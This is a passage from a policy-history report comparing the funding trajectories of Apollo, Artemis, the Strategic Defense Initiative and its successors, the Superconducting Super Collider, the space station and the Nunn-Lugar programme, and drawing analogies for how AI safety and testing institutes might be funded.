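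Competing priorities explain the timing of those cuts well. In August 1967 President Johnson, who had championed the landing, said he would not oppose them. The federal deficit might reach $29 billion, compared with the $8.1 billion his administration had forecast early in the year. American forces in Vietnam had grown substantially, and his Great Society social programmes were under way. According to the Historical Tables, the military's share of federal outlays rose from 41.3% in 1965 to 45.1% in 1968, and the share of programmes now under the Department of Health and Human Services rose from 4.0% in 1965 to 8.4% in 1969.

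Vietnam does not fully explain NASA's cuts, however, because its funding did not recover after the war. By 1975 the military's share had fallen to 25.5%, and NASA's had fallen too, to 1.0%. Social Security and health spending grew instead. This fits Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect, if NASA counts as part of the emergency.

Confidence that the United States was winning the race is the least supported explanation, at least for the start of the decline. Lawmakers had some reason to relax after January 1964, when a Saturn I launch gave the United States greater lifting power than the Soviet Union for the first time. But Johnson was still arguing for money to keep pace with the Soviet Union when the House voted for a $5.18 billion authorization in May 1965, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The First Major NASA Appropriation for the "Moonshot Program"*. *Budget of NASA*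 attributes the loss of support to the landing, which removed the perceived threat, but the landing can explain only the half of the decline that came after July 1969.

Apollo's end date helped NASA defend its funding before the landing and hurt it afterwards. Before the landing, Webb could tell the president that a given cut meant a given delay, and that a delay past 1969 meant breaking a public promise to a dead president. Few agencies can state the effect of a cut so exactly, and Apollo's loss of only 2% in 1967, when everything around it was losing far more, suggests that this helped. After the landing, everyone could see that NASA had done what it had asked for the money to do. In *The Space Shuttle Decision*, the rocket designer Wernher von Braun complains that too many of his NASA colleagues were waiting for another president to "offer us another planet".

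Spending on an engineering project normally falls before the work is finished, but the pressures of 1967 made Apollo's decline steeper and shifted the cuts onto its successor projects. By the time the war was winding down, the deadline had passed, and NASA had no equally strong argument for restoring the funding.

### What ended and what lasted

Six crews landed on the Moon, and NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, Apollo 18, 19 and 20. It also stopped producing the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, and the last one to fly launched the Skylab space station in 1973. NASA had hoped to follow Apollo with a reusable shuttle, a permanent space station, bases on the Moon and a human mission to Mars. Only a scaled-back Space Shuttle won approval at the time. A station was approved later, and the House came within one vote of cancelling it in 1993. The last Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975 to dock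 with a Soviet Soyuz, a smaller version of the joint mission Kennedy had proposed.

NASA survived with its name and civilian status, and so did the sites it had built or enlarged for the landing. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) identifies these as today's Johnson, Kennedy and Stennis space centres. At its peak, Apollo's constituency included about 375,000 contractors' employees in industry and universities, and firms such as Boeing and McDonnell had pressed Webb to spend faster. Policy feedback theory would predict more protection than NASA got. The contractors may have helped keep the agency and its centres open, but they could not keep the budget near its peak.

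The rivalry continued after the landing, and so did the use of space to pursue it. In 1998 prices, the Defense Department's spending on space fell to $4.9 billion in fiscal 1972, overtook NASA's budget in 1982 and reached $23.4 billion in 1988, almost equal to NASA's 1965 peak. When competition with the Soviet Union raised space spending again, the money went to the Defense Department rather than NASA. Kennedy was right to sense in 1963 that a military label was easier to defend than prestige.

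### Artemis and the race with China

Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, dates from a 2017 policy directive, and its supporters now defend it as a race with China. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, describes a bill with $24.9 billion for NASA, including $8.3 billion for Artemis. One stated purpose is to ensure that the United States "wins the race against China to the Moon".

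Artemis has had less money than Apollo, and its annual funding has been flatter. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis by a first landing in 2028. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the landing, and Artemis would take about eleven from the directive that started it. Apollo's annual spending rose tenfold in its first few years, to a peak of about $42 billion. Artemis has averaged about $6 billion a year, and for most of its life its annual funding stayed the same regardless of the engineering problems it faced.

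Some of the gap reflects lower costs, since NASA can now buy from commercial launch companies on fixed-price contracts and already owns facilities that Apollo had to build. Lower costs don't explain the staffing figures as easily. NASA's civil service more than tripled between 1960 and 1964, to nearly 35,000. About one in five of its employees left in 2025, and it now has about 14,000, fewer than before Kennedy's speech.

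The race with China has done more to prevent cuts to NASA's budget than to increase it. In May 2025 the White House, while committed to beating China to the Moon, asked Congress to cut that budget by 24%. In January 2026 Congress rejected nearly all of the cut and provided $24.4 billion. Even so, after inflation, NASA's annual appropriation was worth no more in 2026 than in 2017, excluding extra money from a 2025 budget law. Lawmakers can evidently believe in a race, and say so in a bill, without providing enough money to run it quickly. Apollo's early years, when belief and funding rose together, may be the exception.

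### How far Apollo's case reaches

Apollo shows that a rivalry programme's funding can fall while the rival is still competing, since the Soviet Union committed to a lunar landing only a year before NASA's budget peaked. This single case cannot show how often that happens. The end of construction, the Vietnam War and the new social programmes all began to affect the budget within about two years of each other, so how much each contributed to the decline is a matter of judgement. No one can know what Congress would have done if a Soviet crew had landed first.

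NASA was also an unusual agency, with half or more of its budget going to a single construction project. Testing AI systems has no comparable building phase, so the part of Apollo's decline that came from finishing construction is a poor guide to it. The pattern of the 1967 cuts probably carries over better. Congress protected the project that had to finish first and took the money from the scientific work around it. For a government that sees AI as a race, faster development would be the equivalent of Apollo, and testing would be closer to space science.

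Some of the science was protected, though, because the landing depended on it. At the 1962 meeting, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like and that the programmes that could find out had to rank as high as the landing itself. Kennedy agreed that anything essential to the landing was justified, and the robotic Surveyor landers flew in time to inform Apollo. An AI testing body would have similar protection only if developers needed its results before they could release or sell a model.

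## The Strategic Defense Initiative: a programme that outlived its rival

Unlike Apollo, whose funding fell while the Soviet Union was still competing, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) gained funding as the Soviet Union fell apart. Congress approved a large increase for SDI in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, and its successor agency requested $10.2 billion for fiscal 2026.

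### What Reagan proposed

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme whose ultimate goal was to eliminate "the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". Until then, the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat to destroy the Soviet Union if it attacked. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two countries had agreed to leave themselves almost undefended, so that neither would need to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

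The US had already found a new justification for existing missile defence hardware well before Reagan's SDI began. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history by Congress's auditors, describes Sentinel, a 17-site system that the Johnson administration announced in 1967 to protect cities from a future Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch. Two years later President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and used the same components to protect American missile silos instead. One site opened in October 1975 and closed four months later because it cost too much.

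The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which the Pentagon set up in April 1984, mostly managed research. Through fiscal 1993 it spent $7.9 billion on sensors, $7.4 billion on interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it, $5.2 billion on lasers and particle beams, and $5.0 billion on system design and the software to run a battle. The research was intended to let a president decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. In 1987 the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, moved a first design, with interceptors on the ground and in orbit, into formal development. Its estimated cost fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989, partly because of redesign and smaller quantities and partly because officials changed how they estimated it.

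Critics thought the goal was out of reach for technical and economic reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Star Wars After 10 Years* (1993) argued that the Soviet Union could send huge numbers of decoys along with its warheads, and that battle-management software was bound to be unreliable. If an interceptor cost more than the missile it destroyed, the attacker could win by building more missiles.

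In *Conceptual and Burden Sharing Issues Related to Space-Based Ballistic Missile Defense Interceptors* (1992), the Pentagon acknowledged that the 1987 design would have let through more than half the warheads in a massive attack. The design was meant to strengthen deterrence by making a Soviet first strike less certain to succeed. SDI had therefore lowered its ambitions while the Soviet Union still existed.

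### What Congress provided

The requests and appropriations below come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, which covers SDIO and its two successors. The last column adjusts for inflation with the GDP deflator, a price index for the whole economy. The physicist Frank von Hippel also uses this index in his accounting of missile defence spending.

| Fiscal year | President's request ($ billion) | Appropriation ($ billion) | Appropriation as percentage of 1990 level, after inflation |
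|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 41 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 89 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 70 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 97 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 88 |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 63 |
| 1995 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 62 |
| 1996 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 74 |
| 1998 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 80 |
| 2000 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 73 |
| 2001 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 96 |
| 2002 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 153 |
| 2007 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 162 |
| 2016 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 125 |

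To find how much of its Cold War budget the programme kept, the calculation has to start from the Cold War peak rather than from the much larger budgets after 2001. In cash, the peak was $4.1 billion in fiscal 1992 and the low was $2.8 billion, so the programme kept 68%. After inflation the peak moves to fiscal 1990, because the slightly larger sum in 1992 bought less. Prices rose by about 13% between 1990 and 1995, which gives a retained share of

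$$\frac{2.8/1.13}{4.0} \approx 0.62$$

The agency rounds its figures to the nearest $100 million, which could move the retained share by about two percentage points in either direction. NASA, by comparison, kept about 39% of its peak funding after Apollo. Missile defence had 50% more money in 2002 than in 1990, and the retained share does not reflect that recovery.

### A smaller threat for the same hardware

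The sharpest cut came before the Soviet Union dissolved. In the autumn of 1990, a year after the Berlin Wall opened, Congress reduced the programme's budget from $4.0 billion to $2.9 billion, and the House had wanted $2.3 billion. The Federation of American Scientists attributed the cut to growing disenchantment with a system designed for a Soviet threat that was already declining. The cut is consistent with the programme's funding depending on a rival.

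In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush turned the programme towards a different threat, telling the SDIO to aim for protection against limited strikes, "whatever their source". The new plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, would stop up to 200 warheads, which might come from an accidental launch, a rogue Soviet commander or a smaller country with a few missiles. Its estimated cost was $41 billion.

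The hardware changed much less than the threat. The new plan had half the ground-based interceptors of the 1987 design and a quarter of the space-based ones, even though it faced hundreds of warheads instead of thousands. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that all the systems in it came from the earlier plans. The Department of Defense answered that deterring a Soviet attack had required stopping only some of the warheads, but protecting a city from a single missile meant letting almost nothing through, which took several chances to hit each target. The argument is technically reasonable, but it also let the programme keep much of its hardware by raising the standard the hardware had to meet.

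The Gulf War began the same month. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television showed American Patriot interceptors apparently destroying them. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* reported that longtime critics, including Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had helped the programme win its largest budget so far. The defence analyst Barry Blechman told the paper that centrist Democrats no longer thought opposing missile defence was good politics, because "It's hard to explain to people why they shouldn't be protected." The House's figure rose from $2.3 billion for fiscal 1991 to $3.5 billion for fiscal 1992, and Congress settled on $4.1 billion, 41% more than it had approved for fiscal 1991.

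Congress had acted on a mistaken impression of Patriot's performance in the war. Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break up in flight, and the pieces acted as decoys. On 17 January Patriot crews in Saudi Arabia fired 28 interceptors at five missiles. A software timing error later caused a Patriot unit to miss the Scud that killed 28 Americans in their barracks. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that Patriot had stopped somewhere between "some" and "none" of its targets. These doubts were well known by mid-1992. Later that year Congress dropped its target date for deployment and declined to increase the budget again, but the programme had already received its record appropriation.

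In March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union ended, the Pentagon told Congress that missile defence had become "far more urgent and relevant" than anyone could have projected in the early 1980s. It counted more than 15 countries with ballistic missiles and expected perhaps 20 by 2000. Richardson's model of military spending treats a country's motives unrelated to its rival as constant, but here they grew as the rival disappeared.

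### Brilliant Pebbles, the part that died

The space-based interceptors had a different fate from the organization. The 1987 design put several interceptors inside each of a few hundred large satellites, which would have been expensive and easy to attack. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, instead proposed thousands of small, independent interceptors, which he called Brilliant Pebbles. Each would use its own sensors and computer to ram a Soviet missile soon after launch, before the missile released its warheads.

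Much of the appeal of Brilliant Pebbles was the price. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) reports that Wood thought mass production could cut the cost to $100,000 per interceptor, so even 100,000 would cost only about $10 billion. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* reported that James Abrahamson, the SDIO's recently retired director, estimated the cost of a full system at $25 billion, compared with $69 billion for the design it would replace. By late 1991 the Pentagon planned to spend $11 billion on 1,000 interceptors, or $11 million each. Wood's figure left out launch and ground control, but those costs alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

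Brilliant Pebbles became the official design in 1990, just as the Soviet threat it was meant to counter was disappearing. The limited-strikes plan cut the number of interceptors from about 4,000 to about 1,000. The Pentagon now argued that interceptors in orbit would give constant worldwide coverage and could destroy a chemical or nuclear warhead over the country that launched it. Congress did not accept this argument, and the Missile Defense Act of 1991 kept space-based interceptors out of the first deployment and limited them to research. Deploying them would have breached the ABM Treaty, and many members opposed weapons in space on principle.

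The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994) describes how the project ended. In January 1993 the SDIO downgraded Brilliant Pebbles to a technology demonstration and renamed it the Advanced Interceptor Technology Program. For fiscal 1994 the Pentagon requested $640 million and Congress provided $35 million. In December 1993 the agency ordered both contractors to stop work, after spending nearly $1.1 billion. The auditors found that the project had been well managed and largely on schedule.

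The new justification saved the organization but not this project. Ground-based interceptors could serve the new mission without breaking a treaty, and Congress was willing to pay for them. The projects most at risk were the politically difficult ones that only the old mission had justified.

### Did the programme collapse in 1993?

In May 1993 Aspin, by then Defense Secretary, announced "the end of the Star Wars era", using the critics' nickname for SDI. He renamed the SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, stopped it reporting directly to him, and made theatre defence, which protects troops and allies abroad, its top priority. He cut the previous administration's request for fiscal 1994 from $6.4 billion to $3.8 billion.

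Congress cut the budget by 26% that year, but funding did not collapse. The remaining $2.8 billion was close to the $2.9 billion Congress had provided in fiscal 1991, when the Soviet Union still existed. The budget then stayed level for a year and started to rise.

Aspin's review of defence policy later in 1993 cut planned missile defence spending through fiscal 1999 from $39 billion to $18 billion, according to *Missile defense following the Bottom-Up Review* (Lang, 2016). Congress eventually appropriated $20.0 billion for fiscal 1994 to 1999, close to the smaller plan. Much of the money cut had existed only in plans. GAO found appropriations had averaged 29% below requests since 1985, and blamed the executive for starting projects it could not afford to finish. For example, the SDIO spent $600 million on a laser-pointing experiment called Starlab before cancelling it.

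Funding for the original task shrank far more than the total budget. Two-thirds of Aspin's $18 billion was for theatre defence. Defending American territory, which Reagan had proposed, would get about $600 million a year as a hedge against a future threat. That was 15% of the whole 1990 appropriation before inflation, or about 30% with all the follow-on research included. The organization kept 62% of its peak budget, but after inflation, funding for its original purpose was perhaps a quarter of the 1990 appropriation, even including that research.

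A researcher using Lewis's definition of termination might record the programme as terminated in 1993, because its name, place in the hierarchy and priorities all changed in the same month, though someone looking only at the budget would see just a bad year for funding.

### North Korea, Iran and the end of the treaty

Funding for the defence of American territory recovered in the late 1990s. Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, and for the next three fiscal years Congress gave missile defence more than President Clinton requested, adding $2.6 billion in total. Congress approved these increases before the events of 1998 that supporters later cited most often. In July of that year a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and in August North Korea fired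 a rocket over Japan. Clinton's request then rose from $3.3 billion for fiscal 2000 to $4.5 billion for fiscal 2001.

The largest increase came after George W. Bush became president. His administration requested $8.3 billion for fiscal 2002, nearly double the previous request, and in December 2001 he announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021* (von Hippel, 2021) attributes the rise to the withdrawal and to Bush's order to start deploying ground-based interceptors by the end of 2004 against future Iranian, Iraqi and North Korean missiles. The 2003 invasion of Iraq removed one of these three threats, yet the budget still rose to $9.0 billion by fiscal 2005, which suggests that a programme with several adversaries can lose one without much effect on its funding.

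The organization became the Missile Defense Agency in 2002 and installed the first interceptors in 2004. *MDA and the Color of Money*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this would have been impossible without the research of earlier decades. Aspin's $600 million a year had therefore preserved useful knowledge. A hedge like this works if the knowledge it pays for stays valuable. Interceptor research stayed valuable for a decade, but AI tests can become too easy within months.

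Once the agency had working systems, the cost of buying and maintaining them put pressure on its research budget, as did its funding of Israel's missile defences. CSIS calculates that research, development and testing fell from 96.7% of the agency's budget in 2007 to 67.4% in 2014. Part of the drop reflects a 2008 law that stopped the agency from counting construction and procurement as research. From 2007 to 2016, the whole budget fell by 23% after inflation, although the number of missiles in the world was growing.

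### Golden Dome

Rivalry and plans for interceptors in orbit have both returned with Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. In its explanation of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threats behind its spending. In 2025 the Pentagon requested $25 billion for Golden Dome, including "space-based systems" to intercept missiles, according to Military Times. The government was again pursuing something like Brilliant Pebbles, more than thirty years after the stop-work orders.

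The Pentagon requested all of the $25 billion in a one-time spending bill, separate from the annual appropriations, and the administration wanted to fund much of the following year's work the same way. The Senate Appropriations Committee refused in November 2026. Its *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that funds $9.4 billion of that Golden Dome work through ordinary annual appropriations instead. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that the Republican-led committee thought reliance on one-time laws "threatens" the programme's success. The committee's reasoning suggests that a smaller annual sum may be worth more to the project than a larger one-time payment, because next year's budget can build on it.

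The bill is only a draft. Meanwhile, the White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally holds spending at the previous year's level, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

Golden Dome faces competing priorities even though it has four named adversaries. Jeff Crank, a Republican who chairs the Golden Dome Caucus in the House, said in August 2026 that paying for the war in Iran threatened the project (Novelly, 2026, *Golden Dome Caucus chair says building support...*). Iran is one of the four countries the shield is supposed to defend against, so the war is taking money from a defence against the same country.

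### Was it the threat or the supporters?

Some critics take this history as evidence that the threat never mattered much, and that contractors and their allies in Congress kept missile defence alive by finding new enemies for it. The hardware survived changes of purpose in 1969 and 1991, and Congress added extra money for fiscal 1996 to 1998 before North Korea's launch, which both support this view. The Department of Defense also claimed that the loss of the main enemy had made the programme more urgent, as one would expect from an organization defending its budget.

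But the programme's supporters failed to prevent the 1990 cut, and Martin Marietta and TRW lost Brilliant Pebbles even though their contracts for it had grown to about $1.2 billion in total. Contractor pressure changes slowly, so it is a poor explanation for a budget that fell by 28% one year and rose by 41% the next. The opening of the Berlin Wall, the Scud attacks and, a decade later, a president who wanted to deploy fit those swings better.

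The constituency better explains the funding floor. Even in its worst years the programme received $2.8 billion, far more than a hedge against a distant threat required. The appropriations show how much Congress provided but not who lobbied for it, so this explanation is an inference. The pattern suggests that supporters kept the organization large enough to use the next threat, and that the threat then determined how much it grew and which projects got the money.

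An AI safety institute could change its justification in the same way, because a test for hacking ability is useful whether the attacker is a foreign army or a criminal gang. But it has no comparable industry to support its budget between threats. The new justification would also determine which work continues. An institute funded to counter crime or fraud might keep its hacking tests and lose its alignment research, much as missile defence kept its ground-based interceptors and lost Brilliant Pebbles.

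## After 1991: what was cut and what survived

The Strategic Defense Initiative and its successors kept about 62% of their peak budget, close to the share that the US military kept as a whole. Among other large projects of the period, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, but kept the space station after the president brought Russia into it. It also created a programme to dismantle the weapons that the Soviet Union left behind.

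### The defence drawdown

US defence funding fell every year from fiscal 1985 to fiscal 1998. The dollar figures below are in constant 2001 prices and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*. They exclude the cost of the Gulf War, which allies mostly paid.

| Fiscal year | All national defence ($ billion) | Procurement ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Active-duty personnel (thousands) |
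|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 448.4 | 138.2 | 45.9 | 2,151 |
| 1987 | 416.1 | 107.5 | 49.4 | 2,174 |
| 1989 | 402.6 | 98.7 | 48.0 | 2,130 |
| 1991 | 370.5 | 78.1 | 43.2 | 2,002 |
| 1993 | 334.7 | 59.0 | 42.9 | 1,705 |
| 1996 | 297.5 | 45.2 | 37.5 | 1,471 |
| 1998 | 290.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 1,407 |
| 2000 | 301.6 | 55.1 | 39.0 | 1,382 |
| Lowest level as % of peak | 65 | 33 | 76 | 64 |
| % of the fall complete by 1991 | 49 | 65 | 52 | 22 |

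Procurement of weapons and equipment made up 31% of the budget in 1985 but 58% of the fall in the budget. A government can stop buying aircraft for several years and fly the ones it has, especially after a build-up. Cutting people took longer, although the number in uniform eventually fell by 36%. An AI testing institute has few purchases to postpone, so a cut would reach its staff almost at once.

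Military research and development kept 76% of its peak funding. Missile defence was nearly all research in those years, so that is the right figure to compare it with, and it did somewhat worse despite its supporters in Congress.

About half of the total fall came by fiscal 1991, which ended three months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and 61% came by fiscal 1992, whose defence budget Congress settled in November 1991. Planners had begun adjusting even earlier. The last Reagan budget projected $366 billion for the Pentagon in fiscal 1994, before adjusting for inflation. By February 1991, ten months before the Soviet Union dissolved, the Bush administration had cut that projection to $278 billion, about three-quarters of the way to the $251 billion Congress eventually provided. The U.S. Army War College's *Strategy, Forces and Budgets* traces the decision to shrink the active force by 25%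 to 1989 and 1990.

*The Peace Dividend* (Mehuron, 1999) attributes the start of the decline to large federal deficits and to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms eased tensions with the West. Deficits better explain the first cut, because it applied to a fiscal year that began only seven months after Gorbachev took power. His influence is easier to see from 1989, when the Soviet Union lost its hold on eastern Europe.

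At its low point in 1998, the US military budget was only 3% below its 1980 level, set just after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The drawdown therefore reversed little more than the Reagan build-up. In terms of Richardson's model, most US military spending seems to have had motives other than matching the Soviet Union, or to have quickly acquired them. However, the 1998 budget supported 31% fewer active-duty personnel than the 1980 budget.

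Between 1985 and 2000, the part of the defence budget that funds the Department of Energy's defence work, including the nuclear weapons laboratories, grew by 12% after inflation.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Particle physicists had benefited from the Cold War. Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, describes their research as an insurance policy: nuclear physics had seemed impractical before it led to the atomic bomb, so the United States funded their research to make sure it made the next such discovery before the Soviet Union did.

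In 1983 American physicists proposed the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which would have smashed two beams of protons together at 40 trillion electron volts in a 52-mile circular tunnel. They hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory linked to the origin of mass. They also wanted to regain the lead from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so the collider's supporters were mainly worried about competition from allies.

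President Reagan endorsed the Superconducting Super Collider in 1987, and in 1988 the Energy Department chose a site in Waxahachie, Texas. The House voted 331 to 92 in 1989 to go ahead, at a cost of $5.9 billion. Design changes soon raised the official estimate to $8.2 billion. President Clinton's first budget stretched construction by three years to lower the annual cost, which raised the total to almost $11 billion. The government had promised that a third of the money would come from outside the federal budget. Texas pledged $1 billion, but by 1992 the only foreign pledge was $50 million worth of equipment and other help from India.

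The House voted to end the Super Collider in June 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate rescued it. In 1993 the House again voted against it, by 280 to 150 in June, and the Senate again supported it, by 57 to 42 in September. On 19 October 1993 the House rejected the Senate's position, by 282 to 143 according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 495*, and the Senate gave way. About $2 billion had been spent, and the project was one-fifth complete. The Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider* reported that the final bill included $640 million to begin shutting it down.

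### Did the end of the Cold War kill it?

Kevles thinks the collider was canceled mainly because physics had lost its link to national security. Congress tends to accept high costs when a project serves an important national purpose, and the collider no longer seemed to. Senator Dave Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, said he would have continued the funding if the country had been in a scientific contest with a superpower like the Soviet Union and the project had improved national security, but "we face no such threat." Kevles points out that returning House members also voted against the collider, by 200 to 111, though many observers blamed the 113 new members, who had promised voters spending cuts.

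Over time, the physicist and historian Michael Riordan put more weight on the project itself in explaining the collider's demise. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan 2000) emphasized how the end of the Cold War increased the pressure to reduce deficits and changed the priorities of science policy. Riordan (2016) concluded that the collider was too large and expensive for any one country to build. He blames much of this on how the Reagan administration justified it. Having promised to restore American leadership, the government could offer other countries only junior roles. A 20 TeV machine would have been cheaper, but it was too close to what CERN could eventually build, so the Americans needed 40 TeV, a figure Riordan calls mainly a political choice.

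If he is right, the rivalry justification helped win approval in the 1980s but then made the project harder to sustain, by raising its cost and discouraging partners who might have shared that cost. Riordan estimates that building in Texas instead of next to Fermilab, the existing accelerator laboratory in Illinois, added about another $2 billion. The managers had no proper system for tracking costs and schedules until about 1992, by which time many in Congress thought the project was out of control.

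Cost growth alone is a weak explanation. The estimated cost of CERN's Large Hadron Collider rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion, but CERN finished it and used it to find the Higgs boson. A physicist quoted by the American Physical Society noted that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still received the money to finish.

The effects of the end of the Cold War are hard to separate from those of the collider's own problems, because most of those problems also arose between the supportive vote of 1989 and the hostile one of 1992. A recession began in the same period, and a 1990 budget law limited growth in domestic spending to the rate of inflation. The law also barred Congress from moving savings out of defence, so the collider could not receive money saved by the drawdown. Other physicists, who expected its funding to come out of their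 own grants, testified against it.

A White House memo that Riordan found shows the new priorities. In March 1993 the Energy Department wanted Clinton to write to Japan's prime minister asking for $1 billion for the collider. The memo advised against it because the National Security Council feared the letter would suggest that Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia.

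The loss of the Soviet threat probably explains why Congress stopped excusing the high cost of physics projects, and the collider's own high cost and lack of partners explain why Congress cancelled it in particular. Congress did not turn against the whole field, and it approved several new initiatives in high-energy physics that same year. The rivalry with Europe was as real in 1993 as it had been in 1983, but it did not save the collider. Competition with an ally over prestige was evidently a much weaker argument for funding than competition with an enemy over security.

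### The space station and its new partner

On 23 June 1993, the day before the House's 280 to 150 vote on the collider, an amendment to cancel the space station failed there by 216 to 215. SpacePolicyOnline's *Rep. John Lewis, Space Station Savior, Passes Away* (2020) credits Lewis, a Georgia Democrat, with the deciding vote. That vote was on the station's authorization. Five days later the House voted 220 to 196 to keep the station's appropriation, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993).

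The station had also run over its budget and gone through several redesigns. Unlike the collider, it already had foreign partners. Canada, Japan and several European countries had joined in 1988 and expected to spend about $11 billion of their own money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The station also employed more people in more places. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) gives this as the reason the station survived, and quotes a spokesman for the collider who said that his project was big enough to be visible but too small for its jobs to protect it. Most of the collider's large contracts went to five states, with Texas getting the biggest share.

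The Clinton administration then gave the station a new purpose. In December 1993, the administration and the existing partners invited Russia to join as a full partner. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) lists the reasons. Russia had long experience with space stations, which might save time and money. The work would keep Russian engineers employed on civilian projects, making them less likely to sell missile technology abroad, and would give Russian companies a reason to respect limits on missile exports. The invitation was also meant to show support for President Boris Yeltsin and win votes for the station in Congress.

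*House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin*, AIP's bulletin of June 1994, reported that the House had voted 278 to 155 against another attempt to cancel the station. It attributed the result to the Russian agreement, the redesign, cost-cutting and heavy lobbying by the White House and NASA. It is uncertain how much the agreement contributed to the larger margin, because only two months earlier both supporters and opponents of the station on the House space subcommittee had attacked the plan to use Russian technology (AIP 1994).

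The new purpose also brought obligations. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* puts NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million for fiscal 1994 to 1997, equal to about 8% of the station's budget over four years at its 1994 level. Specialists gathered by Logsdon and Millar in 2000 for a NASA-funded assessment thought that such work had helped turn Russian space companies from weapons to civilian products. Congress was less trusting, and in 2000 it barred station-related payments to Russia unless the president determined that Russia was acting to stop the spread of weapons technology to Iran (Squassoni and Smith, 2005, *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*), which made the station depend partly on Russian behaviour unrelated to spaceflight.

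Even so, Congress had appropriated about $31.8 billion for the station by 2003. The first crew moved in during November 2000.

The Senate gave the two projects almost equal support in September 1993, backing the station by 59 to 40 (the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Bid to Halt U.S.-Russia Space Station*) and the collider by 57 to 42. The station did better in the House, where its wider spread of jobs probably counted for more. The government's new priority of stabilizing Russia also gave the station a partner and a purpose, but it kept the government from asking Japan for money for the collider.

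### Paying to dismantle a rival's weapons

The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, or Nunn-Lugar programme, was a response to the Soviet Union's collapse. In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The fear was that a bankrupt state would lose control of the weapons, or that its scientists would sell their skills to other governments.

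In its early years the programme could draw on about $400 million a year, roughly 0.15% of the defence budget. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Over two decades the programme helped deactivate about 7,600 warheads and destroy hundreds of missiles, silos and bombers. Arms control treaties already required many of these reductions, so they were not all due to the programme, but American money and equipment sped them up and made them easier to verify.

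The agreement with Russia took effect in June 1992 and lapsed in June 2013. Russia refused to renew it on the same terms because it could now afford to do the work itself and disliked giving Americans access to its military sites. A narrower agreement on nuclear security followed, but Russia ended most of that cooperation in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea badly damaged relations with the United States.

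Congress was still willing to fund the programme, but it lost permission to enter the sites in Russia. Governments that rely on voluntary access to AI models run the same risk.

The programme continued after its work in Russia ended by moving to other countries and threats. It helped pay for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons in 2014, and much of its work is now preventing outbreaks of dangerous diseases. The Department of Defense's *FY24 Green Book*, a set of budget tables, lists planned funding of about $346 million a year from fiscal 2025 to 2028, in 2024 prices. That would probably buy less than half of what $400 million bought in 1993.

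### Which features went with survival

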